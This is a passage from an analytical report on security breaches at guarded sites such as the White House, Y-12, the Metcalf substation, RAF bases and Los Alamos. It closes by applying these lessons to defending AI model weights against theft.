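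New officers received 592 hours of training, including 5 on radio communication. Officers and supervisors told the inspectors that recruits struggled to give complete information over the radio. The equipment was also old. The Secret Service had spent $4.8 million a year maintaining and replacing radios until the mid-2000s, then cut the base budget for equipment to about $500,000. Better training might have produced a clearer first message, but it would not have fixed the dispatcher's failed broadcast.

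### Everyone expected someone else to stop him

The response team relied on the dog and believed that nobody could get through the bushes, according to the department's earlier review, quoted in beSpacific's *Executive Summary of DHS Report on White House Incursion*. The officer outside the door left the doorway clear so that the team could act, and he mistakenly thought the doors were locked. His colleagues expected the officer inside to lock them.

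Any one of these expectations would have been reasonable if someone had checked it. A site with several layers of guards works only if each guard leaves some of the job to the others. But the Secret Service had never trained its uniformed officers, response team and agents together. It had no exercise for an intruder who got past the response team, because staff considered that "unthinkable."

The officers on duty were also inexperienced. Of the 12 whom the inspectors interviewed about key posts, 6 had worked at the White House for a year or less. At least three of those guarding posts inside the mansion had not completed the training for those posts. The White House branch was 96 officers short, and half of the 20 or so people directly involved were working overtime, though they said they had not felt overly tired.

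### Phone calls at Y-12

The guards at Y-12 had minutes rather than seconds to respond, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that nobody promptly sent an officer to check the alarms. Supervisors eventually dispatched the first two responders by cell phone, which the site's security plans generally prohibited.

A radio message, unlike a phone call, reaches every guard on the channel, including any who could add that another alarm has just gone off nearby. The plant's radio system was also encrypted and could record conversations. Because guards had used phones, the inspectors lacked a complete record of who had told whom what.

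The first officer to arrive, Kirk Garland, said he did not notice the three activists until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender. He did not draw his gun. The inspectors also found that when a supervisor asked him to keep watch while putting on protective gear, he kept looking at other parts of the site.

Garland lost his job and disputed the criticism. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Fired Y-12 Guard Defends Actions During Security Breach* (2014), he had left his gun holstered because he could tell the activists were not a threat. He told Huotari (2012), in *Guard, union president defend security officer performance during Y-12 breach*, that he had done his job exactly as he had been trained to for 30 years. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* reports that Megan Rice said Garland never took his eyes off the three of them. Garland lost his final appeal for reinstatement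 in 2014.

Garland's decision not to draw his gun is easier to defend than his failure to take control of three strangers and their bags. But other people had caused the delay of about half an hour before he arrived. Albaugh, the NNSA's contracting officer, criticized both the patrol's late arrival and its failure to take control, according to Oak Ridge Today.

The lockdown came later still, after a supervisor had arrived, and included vehicle barriers, tactical teams, armored patrols and a search for other intruders. The guards could have started at least some of this without knowing who the three intruders were. A second group coming through the fence that night would have had the same half hour undisturbed.

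### Who found out at Metcalf, and when

At Metcalf, where the control center operator had dismissed the fence alarms, reporting remained slow even after staff found the hole. The foreman who saw it at 6:00 a.m. told his supervisor, who told PG&E's corporate security department at 7:13. A security employee there told the supervisor to call the sheriff. Deputies arrived at about 7:30. The Grid Control Center, whose operators manage the flow of power, heard nothing until 10:52, when an electrician arrived for work, found the deputies and called to report it.

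PG&E already required employees entering a substation to look for vandalism and report anything abnormal to the responsible control center. The foreman looked but did not call the control center. The delay of almost five hours did no harm because the thieves had only taken tools. If they had damaged a transformer, the grid operators would have been running it without knowing that anyone had tampered with it.

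PG&E also recommended "3-way communication," in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it and the first confirms it. This might have prevented the dispute over whether the control center had asked the guards to do anything that night. Neither the guards nor the operators had training in the method.

At both Metcalf and the White House, people outside the security staff sometimes found the damage. Chaffetz told the 2015 hearing that after a man fired a rifle at the White House in 2011, the Secret Service could not confirm the shots until a housekeeper found broken glass four days later. A site should therefore give every electrician and cleaner one number to call, and the person who answers should be responsible for telling everyone else.

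### Why relayed messages fail when seconds count

Repeating an instruction takes a few seconds, which is a serious delay when an intruder is 30 seconds from the door but trivial at a substation with hours to spare.

Suppose a plan depends on four steps: a patrol officer radios the control room, the staff there understand the message, a dispatcher rebroadcasts it, and an officer at the door hears it and turns the lock. If each step takes 6 seconds, the door locks after 24 seconds, with 6 seconds to spare. Repeating one step because a message was muffled would use up that margin.

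Reliability declines along the chain too. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four work is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

The plan fails about one time in three, although everyone involved is fairly reliable. An alarm that sounds directly at the door leaves only two steps, the alarm and the officer's reaction. If each step is still 90 percent reliable, both succeed 81 percent of the time, and together they take 12 seconds. Keeping the radio relay as a backup raises the success rate to about 88 percent, because the officer has two chances to get the warning.

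A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons than the main system. The White House had radios, alarm panels and an emergency alert, but nearly all of them depended on someone hearing them. The alert equipment in the mansion was silent, the control room was too loud, and the dog handler did not have his earpiece in. The warning at the door came from the sight of an officer's drawn gun.

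The drawback of direct alarms is that nobody filters out the harmless ones first. If a deer outside can set off an alarm in an office building, the people who work there will soon want it silenced. A site should reserve direct alarms for strong evidence, such as an officer pressing a button after seeing someone climb the fence. Evidence of this kind triggered the White House alert that night, which weakens the case for muting it.

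### The risk of shooting a harmless person

The main objection to faster escalation is that hurried guards may kill someone who is only confused. After the intrusion, Chaffetz said he wanted "overwhelming force" against anyone who ran at the White House. The Intercept (2014) argued against turning the lawn into a "kill zone" and described Gonzalez as an Iraq war veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder.

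The DHS Office of Inspector General agreed with the officers who did not shoot the intruder. Department policy allowed deadly force only if they reasonably believed that someone posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and never just to stop a person from fleeing. The officers did not know the intruder had a knife, and the president's family was not in the building. The inspectors concluded that ignoring orders and running toward the White House did not justify shooting him.

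The officers could not rule out that he was carrying a bomb, and the decision would have been harder if the helicopter had left ten minutes later. But people who run and ignore orders are often ill or drunk, so this behavior alone is weak evidence of a bomb. Shooting also endangers others. OPB's *Suspect dead after opening fire near White House security checkpoint* (2026) reports that when a man opened fire near a White House checkpoint in May 2026 and officers shot back, a bullet hit a bystander, and an official could not say who fired it. PBS reports that officers had arrested the same man in July 2025 after he tried to enter another checkpoint and claimed to be Jesus Christ.

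That is a good objection to escalating straight to force, but slow escalation can also make a shooting more likely. The officer inside the White House drew her gun only after failing to lock the door or restrain Gonzalez by hand. With a few more seconds of warning, she might have locked him out. An independent panel that reviewed the intrusion made a similar argument about the fence. Connecticut Public (2014) quotes its finding that a fence so easy for "pranksters" and mentally ill people to climb put officers in a "precarious position," because they had to decide very quickly whether to use lethal force.

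The department's review, as quoted by beSpacific, found that training did not prepare officers for "non-lethal force scenarios" such as keeping a person who ignores orders out of the mansion.

### Quick responses that are easy to undo

In a graded response, the more harm a step would do if the alarm turned out to be harmless, the more evidence staff need before taking it. They can lock a door on the first credible alarm, before anyone has assessed it, because they can unlock it a minute later. Releasing a dog requires more evidence because a bite injures someone, and shooting requires the most. In October 2014, dogs helped stop another White House fence jumper before he reached the building (KPBS, 2014).

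Locking a door also gives the guards time. Suppose an intruder is 30 seconds from an open door when the alarm sounds, and the guards need 20 seconds to assess the alarm and 60 to respond. They arrive 50 seconds too late. If the door locks at the alarm and takes two minutes to force, the comparison becomes:

20 + 60 = 80 seconds, which is less than 30 + 120 = 150

The guards now have 70 seconds to spare, and nobody has had to judge the intruder's intentions. The department's review listed the lack of an automatic lock on the White House doors among the factors in the intrusion, according to International Business Times' *Secret Service Flaws Like Lack Of Training, Technical Missteps, Facilitated White House*.

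Locks may keep the response team out or trap staff with the intruder, so responders need a way in and everyone else needs a way out. Needless lockdowns are also a nuisance. Fifty a year, at five minutes each, would close a door for about four hours in total. That is tolerable for most buildings, but staff may still push to disable the system, as the Secret Service's own divisions did with the audible alarm. Shortening each lockdown is a better response to such complaints than switching off the trigger.

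### What drills measure

Y-12's equipment tests before the break-in could show whether components worked, but they could not reveal that nobody would promptly send a patrol. A drill can show whether an alarm leads to a locked door or a guard in the right place, and how long that takes.

A useful drill records when the sensor goes off, when the operator understands the alarm, when the order goes out, when the guard leaves and when the guard arrives. The site can then see which step to fix. One realistic drill at the White House would probably have revealed that the alarm was silent, because the officer at the door would not have moved.

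Drills are much worse at proving that a response is reliable. A response that works only 75 percent of the time still has about a 1 in 18 chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident that a response fails no more than 1 time in 20, a site would need 59 successful drills in a row. Averages can also hide failures. Nine drills of 20 seconds and one of 90 average 27 seconds, which is within a 30-second limit even though one drill exceeded it by a minute.

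Danielle Gray, a member of the independent panel, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the average uniformed Secret Service officer trained for about 25 minutes in all of fiscal year 2013. Comparable forces spent between 5 and 25 percent of their time on training, or at least 100 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. Fewer than 5 percent of regular White House officers took the three-day refresher course in fiscal 2013 and 2014, so most probably got no refresher training.

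A week after the intrusion, the Secret Service introduced ten hours of mandatory training, six of them practical. By early 2016 it had held 18 joint exercises or classes, but it said that staff shortages and the election campaign prevented a regular schedule. GAO's *U.S. Secret Service*, an audit with figures through fiscal year 2018, found that the agency had still not met the panel's training targets. Drills take officers away from their posts, so they are easy to cancel when a force is short of people. If too few officers volunteered for overtime, the White House branch's procedures required supervisors to cancel "unnecessary" training before forcing anyone to work a day off.

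## Whether these patterns cause breaches

Inquiries keep finding the same defects, and the defects existed before anyone broke in. It therefore seems that they caused the breaches, and that the guards would have stopped the intruders if the sites had fixed them.

The easiest thing to check is whether the failures came before the breaches, and most did. One of Y-12's cameras had been out of service for six months when activists broke in, and the Secret Service had muted its alert equipment a year before Omar Gonzalez climbed the White House fence. The job cuts and the leaked test at Y-12 reflect badly on the site's management, but they happened after the break-in and so could not have caused it.

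The other two claims are harder to test because investigators seldom look at sites that had no breach, and nobody can repeat a break-in with the camera working to see whether the outcome changes.

### Sites where nothing happened

Inquiry reports on breached sites can't show by themselves whether a failure makes breaches more likely, because that depends on how common the failure is at other sites. Suppose intruders breach 5 of 100 sites, and investigators find a backlog of broken cameras at 4 of the 5. If 80 of the 100 sites have such a backlog, the breach rate is 5 percent both at sites with one (4 of 80) and at sites without (1 of 20), so the backlog made no difference. If only 20 sites have a backlog, the rates are 20 percent (4 of 20) and 1.25 percent (1 of 80), so sites with a backlog are 16 times as likely to be breached.

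Audits of two sites that had not had a break-in comparable to Y-12's supply a little of the missing information. The DOE Office of Inspector General summarized both in its 2015 audit of Y-12. At the Nevada National Security Site, auditors found no sign that security was generally managed badly, but the installation of Argus, the alarm system also used at Y-12, ran late and over budget because of poor project management and funding problems. At Los Alamos, a $245 million security upgrade cost up to $41 million more than it should have and finished nearly a year late, partly because nobody made construction contractors promptly correct inferior work.

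Troubled contracts and late security projects therefore seem common across the American nuclear complex, so they only weakly explain why the break-in happened at Y-12 in particular. Slow camera repairs may be more specific to Y-12, since Pantex had a stricter repair rule.

Another problem with comparing breached and unbreached sites is that most sites never face a serious attempt. A site with dead cameras and inattentive guards can go decades without a breach if nobody tries to get in. Covert tests avoid this problem because the testers make the attempts themselves. In 2009, GAO investigators carried bomb components past the Federal Protective Service's contract guards at all ten federal buildings they tried, in four cities. If the guards had caught a quarter of such attempts on average, the investigators would have got through all ten only about 6 percent of the time. The sample is small,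 and a lobby checkpoint differs from a nuclear perimeter, but the result shows that guarded buildings can have serious weaknesses even if no breach has occurred.

Whether a site has been breached does not, by itself, show whether a defect there matters. The most useful evidence would compare how often the same testers get through at sites with the defect and at sites without it. Governments hold some of this data and have good reasons not to publish it.

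### Warnings seen in hindsight

Investigators also know the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the founding experiment on how such knowledge affects judgment. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff did not tell one group the outcome, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

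Students who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimates were 21 percent without the information and 38 percent with it. The ending students had read also affected which facts in the account they judged relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they could not set it aside.

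An inspector reading Y-12's old maintenance lists is in much the same position as the students. The broken camera stands out because the inspector knows the intruders cut through the fence beside it. Before the break-in, the camera was one entry in a daily report that managers had stopped reading closely.

Long lists make this worse. If each fault on a list of 200, about the length of the Argus users' list, had a 2 percent chance of seeming relevant to the next breach, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one would seem relevant. Investigators at such a site will nearly always be able to report that somebody had warned management.

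Rankings made before the breach are better evidence. Argus users had marked 36 faults as critical, so an inspector could check whether the faults that mattered in 2012 were among them. An inquiry could also follow Fischhoff's design by giving the old list to security managers from another site without telling them the outcome. If they pick out the camera that mattered in the breach, the warning was clear at the time, but the managers at the breached site deserve more sympathy if the others pick twenty different items.

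Hindsight distorts judgments about how clear a warning was, but it doesn't change whether equipment was broken. The camera at Y-12 was out, and a policy of repairing every camera within a few days would have applied to it even if no one foresaw the break-in.

### How the question shapes the finding

Inquiries may also agree because they ask similar questions. PG&E reviewed the Metcalf burglary to find the causes of "the failure to validate alarms," so the reviewers had settled on alarm handling as the problem before they listed any causes. They sorted their findings under alarm systems, policies and procedures, training, environment, people and management, and found something to put under every heading, perhaps because they felt pressure not to leave one blank.

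Investigations also differ in how broadly they assign blame. At Joint Base Andrews, the Air Force's inspector general blamed human error at the gate and found no systemic problem. At Y-12, the DOE Office of Inspector General found "multiple system failures on several levels," including poor maintenance, misunderstood policies, tight federal funding and a fractured management structure. Another inspector could reasonably have found a systemic problem at Andrews too, because the gate had malfunctioned six times in a year and no office was responsible for checking it, although Y-12 may well have been the worse-run site.

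The Air Force was investigating itself, while the energy department's inspector general had spent years criticizing the contractors at Y-12. It's hard to know how much this influenced either verdict. Readers can partly guard against this by giving more weight to particular facts, such as how many months a camera was out of service, than to the general diagnosis at the front of the report. When investigators with different employers find the same fact, it is unlikely to be a product of the template.

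### Whether repairs would have stopped the intruders

The claim that repairs would have prevented the breach is strongest at Andrews. A working gate would probably have kept the man off the flight line, because he had shown no sign of wanting to climb a barrier.

The same claim is much weaker for any single repair at Y-12, because the officer missed the intruders even on the working camera. If the officer had seen them, someone would still have had to send a patrol promptly.

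When several things must all go right, fixing one of them may achieve little. Suppose a site always detects intruders and has fast guards, but its officers assess alarms correctly only one time in five and then dispatch a guard promptly only one time in five. It stops:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 1 intruder in 25. Perfect assessment would raise this to 1 in 5. Perfect dispatching would do the same. Fixing both would stop every intruder, although either repair alone leaves the site failing four times out of five.

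This makes blame hard to divide. An inspector could truthfully say of each defect that repairing it alone would probably not have prevented the breach, even though the defects together caused it. The contractor responsible for each defect will want to cite that finding. For the same reason, a site can fix the most embarrassing item in an inquiry report and remain almost as easy to enter as before.

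### Metcalf after the shooting

Failures that recur after a warning are better evidence of causation, because someone identified the defect before the breach it is supposed to explain. Metcalf is the most useful example.

On April 16, 2013, gunmen fired more than 100 rifle rounds at PG&E's Metcalf substation from outside its fence. They hit 17 transformers and caused about $15 million in damage. PG&E rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

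Within the month, PG&E had responded to the gunmen's attack by hiring local police and round-the-clock private guards and putting up lights and temporary fencing. In May it commissioned outside reviews, including one of the control center that handled its alarms. The reviewers delivered their recommendations on the control center in September 2013.

The work on procedures and training went much more slowly. PG&E later acknowledged that its main short-term focus had been physical upgrades at Metcalf. Formal work on the control center's procedures began in April 2014, about seven months after the recommendations arrived. In July, PG&E advertised for more operators and hired a consultant to write procedures and training materials. The burglars cut the fence on August 27, before this work had produced a new alarm procedure or a trained operator.

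Guards patrolled inside the substation immediately after the shooting, but PG&E's review, which is heavily redacted on this point, indicates that they were later restricted because they lacked training. PG&E restored the patrols right after the burglary.

PG&E completed the alarm procedures and training within about two weeks of the burglary, so lack of know-how probably wasn't the reason they had been delayed for almost a year. PG&E's plan after the burglary also included developing a process to "prioritize, fund, implement and track recommendations from security evaluations." It apparently had no adequate process for this when it received the 2013 recommendations.

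Reviewers had identified poor alarm handling, the company had not fixed it, and an operator then cleared the alarms without sending anyone. This is fairly good evidence that poor alarm handling contributed to the burglary.

This evidence is not conclusive, though. The statement that earlier evaluations had identified the alarm and training problems comes from a review written after the burglary. The only recommendation the review specifies is broad, to develop comprehensive security policies and procedures. If the 2013 reports contained dozens of recommendations, a couple were bound to match the next incident. Better alarm procedures also would not have made the guards patrol the fence.

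The shooting also differed from the burglary because the gunmen never needed to cross the fence, so the defects that let the burglars in cannot explain the damage of 2013. PG&E had just lost 17 transformers to rifle fire, so its decision to build walls first was reasonable, even though walls were a poor defense against bolt cutters. The same operators watched many of PG&E's other sites, so a fairer test of alarm handling would count undetected break-ins at all those sites before and after the September training. That count would be much stronger evidence than a single burglary.

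### Earlier warnings at Y-12

Y-12 had a longer record of criticism, but much of it concerned other problems. The earlier reports that the inspector general listed in the 2012 inquiry dealt with irregular guard tests, shortened combat training, badly designed concrete barriers and incentive fees. The inspector general had worried about the site for years, but had not predicted in these reports that guards would ignore a fence alarm. The department's 2008 inspection was more relevant to the breach because it found problems with cameras, which the site fixed and then let deteriorate.

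The 2015 audit is more informative about what happened after the problems were known. Nuisance alarms still distracted operators, and the DOE Office of Inspector General warned managers not to let the operators become complacent. Y-12 used the badge technology from its new security system, Argus, in only about 1 percent of its buildings. It also spent more than $1 million upgrading a separate access system that could not be connected to Argus, which gave the console operators more work.

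Managers told the auditors that nobody had raised the faults in the screen maps before the system went live, but the auditors found evidence that people had raised them in June 2011, almost six months before the changeover began. A request to keep the faults out of daily project meetings may explain why managers did not remember hearing about them.

*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, treats the audit as proof that the government failed to learn from the 2012 break-in. It wrongly describes the overhaul as a result of the break-in. Y-12 had chosen Argus in 2004 and was already installing it in 2012. The decision to keep the old sensors came before the break-in, so it cannot show that managers ignored the lesson. Leaving nearly half of the significant faults unresolved afterwards could be evidence that they did.

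POGO's complaint about money is better supported. The NNSA said it had to drop the new sensors and wiring because it could make only $80 million available, but the project cost a little over $50 million. The audit gives both figures without explaining the difference.

### Why known defects persist

If sites know about their defects, the five patterns cannot fully explain breaches, because there must also be a reason the defects go unfixed. Two scholars who studied other kinds of accident have proposed possible reasons.

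In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. Vaughan showed that engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analyzed the damage and decided it was within acceptable limits, and each safe return seemed to confirm the decision. She called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

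Her account fits the cameras at Y-12 well, because people there came to see the substitute measures as normal. Punishing rule-breakers would not have helped much, because few people thought they were breaking a rule.

A change in the organization's sense of what is normal explains Metcalf less well. PG&E had classified untrained operators as a problem, commissioned a report and scheduled the solution. The low priority of the work is probably the better explanation.

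In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. A new guard may be a thief. Guards may also relax because they assume others are watching. Managers who believe the site has become safer may take risks that offset the improvement.

The arithmetic of relaxing is unforgiving. Suppose one guard working alone would notice 90 percent of intruders. Two equally alert guards, judging independently, would notice 99 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and notices only 60 percent, the two together notice:

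1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

That is worse than the single guard. In this example the second guard is an improvement only if both stay above about 68 percent.

Sagan's account fits the White House breach, where the officers relied on a locked door, a dog and one another. It also fits the Y-12 breach, where headquarters had justified a smaller security budget partly by pointing to new technology.

If Vaughan is right, a site should bring in outsiders who are not yet used to its defects and set a fixed expiry date for every exception. Sagan's argument suggests using fewer, more independent layers and testing each one on its own. Both accounts imply that ordering repairs will not, by itself, produce a lasting fix. Y-12's experience between 2008 and 2012 supports this, though budget pressure during those years would also explain why the equipment deteriorated.

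The accounts compete with the five patterns only in explaining why the same alarm problem is back three years later. Both can be true of a particular breach, because an ignored alarm can let an intruder through no matter why the operator ignored it.

### Brize Norton and the British review

The break-in at RAF Brize Norton on June 20, 2025, fits the five patterns poorly. Members of Palestine Action, a pro-Palestinian protest group, damaged two Voyager refueling aircraft. The BBC's *RAF base 'much safer' after Palestine Action break-in* puts the damage at £7 million. Prosecutors charged five people, and the government soon banned the group as a terrorist organization.

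In *Defence*, a record of a parliamentary exchange ten days after the break-in, Lewis (2025) asked why the fences at RAF bases apparently had no sensors. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, replied that the fences the government had inherited at many air bases "were not designed to keep everyone out." If the fence had no sensors, the breach can't be explained by guards ignoring a fence alarm or technicians failing to repair a fence sensor. The closest of the five patterns is the assumption that nobody would seriously attack, since that assumption determines which defences a base is built with.

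The government's strategic defense review, published on June 2, gave a warning of sorts. A ministerial statement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) describes the review as having identified Brize Norton among the sites that needed further investment. But the minister was summarizing the review almost three months after the break-in, and the full document ran to 130 pages, according to Healey in *Strategic Defence Review*. "Further investment" can also mean spending unrelated to security, such as a new hangar roof. In any case, no one could have secured a large airfield in the 18 days between the review's publication and the break-in.

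The Ministry of Defence began a security review of all its sites. By September, according to Hansard, Brize Norton had an automated system that tracked movement around its operational aircraft and reported to a central control room. The ministry had also ordered more patrols and checks on the condition of cameras, gates and barriers. It had approved money for surveillance drones at eight sites, with plans for 31 more, and was considering financial incentives to recruit guards where posts were hardest to fill.

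In an update in *MOD Security Review*, Carns (2025) added that new detection cameras were working at several main air bases and that staff watched the Brize Norton control room around the clock. The ministry was also buying a system to manage incident reports and another to show the state of physical security at its sites in real time. The second system could make a broken camera harder to forget, although staff at Y-12 forgot about their broken cameras despite having a daily list of broken equipment.

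According to *Military Bases* (Carns, 2025), the ministry had assessed and ranked every military site by November 28 and was still reviewing them individually. It had left longer-term improvements to a defense investment plan it was preparing that autumn. A July briefing by the House of Lords Library (2026) refers to the "Defence investment plan 2026," so the decisions appear to have been delayed until 2026.

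The public record of progress in 2026 consists largely of reassurance. In late September, police arrested five men near RAF Fairford, a Gloucestershire base that American bombers had been using, over a suspected plot against it. They arrested a sixth on October 1. *Downing Street insists RAF Fairford is 'safe' after US withdraws bombers* (McKeon, Ng and Hall) reports that all six were released on bail and that police said they had found petrol but no explosive devices in the vans involved. The United States withdrew its bombers. The defense secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain had "tried and tested approaches" to defending its bases. Less than a year earlier, the ministry had said the same bases suffered from years of under-investment.

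Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, would not directly link the withdrawal to the incident, according to Xinhua's *British gov't says RAF Fairford base safe after U.S. withdraws bombers* (2026). Nobody reported that the suspects had crossed the fence, so the case is weak evidence of whether Fairford's perimeter would have held. It is worth studying because police stopped the plot outside the base, so an inquiry could test the fence and guards without the pressure to explain a disaster.

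Chatham House's *After the RAF Fairford incident, the UK should develop its homeland defence* (2026) called for a force dedicated to protecting bases and infrastructure at home. In November, after at least ten American refueling planes left RAF Mildenhall, the government again described its bases as safe (McNicholas and MacAskill, 2026, *Britain says its bases are safe after US refueling planes evacuated*). Within days, Members of Parliament called for better protection (Harding, 2026, *British MPs seek better protection for US war planes*).

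### What a count of break-ins can show

The ministry has published one set of figures that might show whether security is improving. Carns told Parliament in late November that the ministry had detected 3 break-ins at RAF bases in 2022, 5 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 8 so far in 2025. The UK Defence Journal reported that the Army's figures for the same years were 5, 5, 0 and 3, and that the Navy had one break-in, in 2023.

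The rise in RAF break-ins from 3 in 2022 to 8 in 2025 could be due to chance. If break-ins were equally likely in both years, 11 of them would split at least this unevenly nearly one time in four. Chance is a little less likely because the count rose steadily in between and the 2025 figure covers only part of the year, but the numbers are too small to be sure either way.

Better detection could also produce the rise by itself. The ministry can count only the break-ins it knows about:

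detected break-ins = actual break-ins × share detected

Reported break-ins can rise just because the RAF detects more of them. If intruders broke into RAF bases 10 times in both 2022 and 2025, and the RAF noticed 30 percent of the break-ins in 2022 and 80 percent in 2025, it would report 3 and then 8. The count could even rise while security improved. If there were 15 break-ins in 2022 and the RAF detected 20 percent, it would report 3. If new fences then cut the number to 10 in 2025 and new cameras caught 80 percent of those, it would report 8.

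The UK Defence Journal reports that Carns linked the recent rise to stronger reporting, but in his written answer he said only that the ministry had made incidents easier to report. The new tracking system and the other measures came after June 2025, when the count had already doubled from 3 to 6 by the end of 2024. Unless the RAF had improved its detection earlier, these changes can explain only the last increase, from 6 to 8.

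The ministry counted a trespasser only if there was some evidence of forced entry, so a man waved through the gate without proper credentials, as at Andrews, would not have appeared in its figures. But forced entries are probably easier to count than other kinds, because a cut fence stays cut until someone finds it. The share detected may therefore not have changed as much as in the example.

The ministry could make the figures more useful by recording how it learned of each break-in. Guards catching eight intruders at the fence would be a better sign than patrols finding eight holes the next morning. The ministry could also send its own testers over or through the fences and record how many the guards notice. If guards noticed 8 in 10 test intrusions, 8 detected break-ins would suggest about 10 real ones. If they noticed 2 in 10, the same count would suggest about 40.

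## When the target is data instead of material

Staff at an air base will eventually notice a cut fence or a damaged engine, but a thief who copies a file may leave no trace. The original stays in place, the machine keeps running, and nothing is missing at the next inventory.

Recovering a stolen drive doesn't undo the theft the way recovering stolen uranium does, because the thief may still have copies of the data, and police usually can't tell how many exist.

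At a company that trains AI models, the most valuable data is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The American research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, so a thief with the weights avoids nearly all of the expense.

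### The Los Alamos flash drive

Data can leave a guarded site unnoticed. On October 17, 2006, during a drug investigation, local police searched the home of a former employee of a subcontractor at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on nuclear weapons. They found a flash drive with images of classified documents, and more than 200 classified documents on paper.

The laboratory had not noticed the loss. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007), the Energy Department's inspector general said that the loss might never have come to light without this chance discovery, and that its full extent might never be known. A later notice of violation counted 1,219 pages and a dozen data devices, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

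The employee, a 22-year-old archivist, had been scanning documents for a searchable archive. She worked in a vault-type room, a secured room for classified material. After a breach in 1999, the energy secretary had ordered the laboratory to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices. Friedman's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that nobody had disabled the ports on the classified computers in that room. Staff had discussed the problem by email about six months before the police search and copied in the NNSA's local office.

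The laboratory had also bought locks for the computer racks after a security scare in 2002, but managers later decided that racks inside a vault-type room did not need locking. They relied on the room's door much as the aircrew at Joint Base Andrews relied on the gate. Friedman concluded that locked racks would most likely have prevented the removal of the electronic files.

Nobody from outside was checking the computers. The NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half employees for this work and did not physically inspect them. The department was normally due to inspect every two years but had not done so for about four.

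Two years before the police search, an inventory at the same laboratory had indicated that two disks of classified data were missing, and the director halted work. According to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2006), the disks had never existed, and the stoppage cost $365 million or more. Inventories did not reveal the actual loss in 2006 because they check for missing objects, and copying data does not remove any.

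The laboratory's operator found that the archivist had deliberately broken at least 11 security rules. Bodman (2007), then the energy secretary, listed "reliance on administrative rather than engineered security controls" among the underlying causes in *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures*. In other words, the laboratory had told people not to copy files when it could have prevented them from copying. He ordered inspections of people entering and leaving vault-type rooms, and wanted classified material moved into fewer of them.

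The University of California ran the laboratory until June 2006. NNSA fined the university $3 million (*Final Notice of Violation*, 2007) and later accepted $2.8 million (NNSA, 2007). According to POGO, a 2000 plan to remove portable media from the whole nuclear weapons complex would have cost $10 million to $15 million, but NNSA killed it.

### How long a model takes to copy

A large AI model contains far more data than an archive of scanned documents, but it can still fit on something very small. The size of the file depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and on how precisely the company stores each one:

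1 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

Many companies store weights at 8 or 16 bits, which makes the file two or four times as large as it would be at 4 bits. RAND advises defenders to assume 4 bits anyway, because models still work fairly well after rounding. RAND wrote in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. Memory cards the size of a fingernail have held a terabyte for years, so one card can hold two copies of the model in this example.

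The 500 gigabytes take about 8 minutes to move at 1 gigabyte a second and about 83 minutes at 100 megabytes a second.

Copying time counts as delay in the time condition for a guarded perimeter. Suppose an alarm sounds as an intruder starts copying, the guards need 15 minutes to assess it and respond, and the intruder needs 3 minutes to leave. At the faster speed, copying takes 8 minutes, so the intruder is gone after 11 minutes, before the guards can respond. At the slower speed, the guards have more than an hour to spare. A site can therefore gain time by ensuring that no machine with access to the weights has a fast, open port.

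Slowing down copying helps only if there is an alarm. The archivist at Los Alamos was allowed in the room and worked on a project that lasted nearly a year, so copying speed hardly mattered.

### Keeping intruders out and keeping the target in

Guards can try to stop intruders before they reach the target (denial) or before they leave with it (containment). Suppose a sensor detects an intruder at the fence, the intruder reaches the target after 6 minutes, and the guards arrive after 10.

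A saboteur with explosives has already succeeded by the time the guards arrive, so only denying access to the target works against sabotage. A uranium thief who needs 2 minutes to collect the material and 6 to get out is still on the site at that point, and the guards can take the uranium back. A data thief copying a 500-gigabyte model at 1 gigabyte a second still has 4 minutes of copying left.

Containment therefore looks as promising for data as for uranium, but it leaves much less room for error. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, so it is easier to find in a search. If the thief gets past the gate, police can still chase the car and recover the uranium. A memory card is easy to miss, and once it is off the site the thief can copy it again or send its contents anywhere, so the guards have to close every exit before the first copy leaves.

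An intruder caught carrying nothing may still have done harm. RAND warns that someone who has had access to a machine even once may leave behind a device or software that gives access later. For a site that has to withstand criminal groups and dishonest employees, its recommendations include frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example) and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices (monthly, for example).

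If the man who wandered around Andrews for five hours had been in a data center instead, the breach would have been more expensive to resolve. The Air Force could search the plane he had boarded, but a data center's operators would have had to work out which machines he had been near and inspect them, perhaps taking them out of service, before they could call the breach harmless.

### Encryption, keys and checkpoints

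Uranium is as useful to a thief as to its owner, but a thief who steals a whole rack of encrypted drives can't use any of the files on them without the key.

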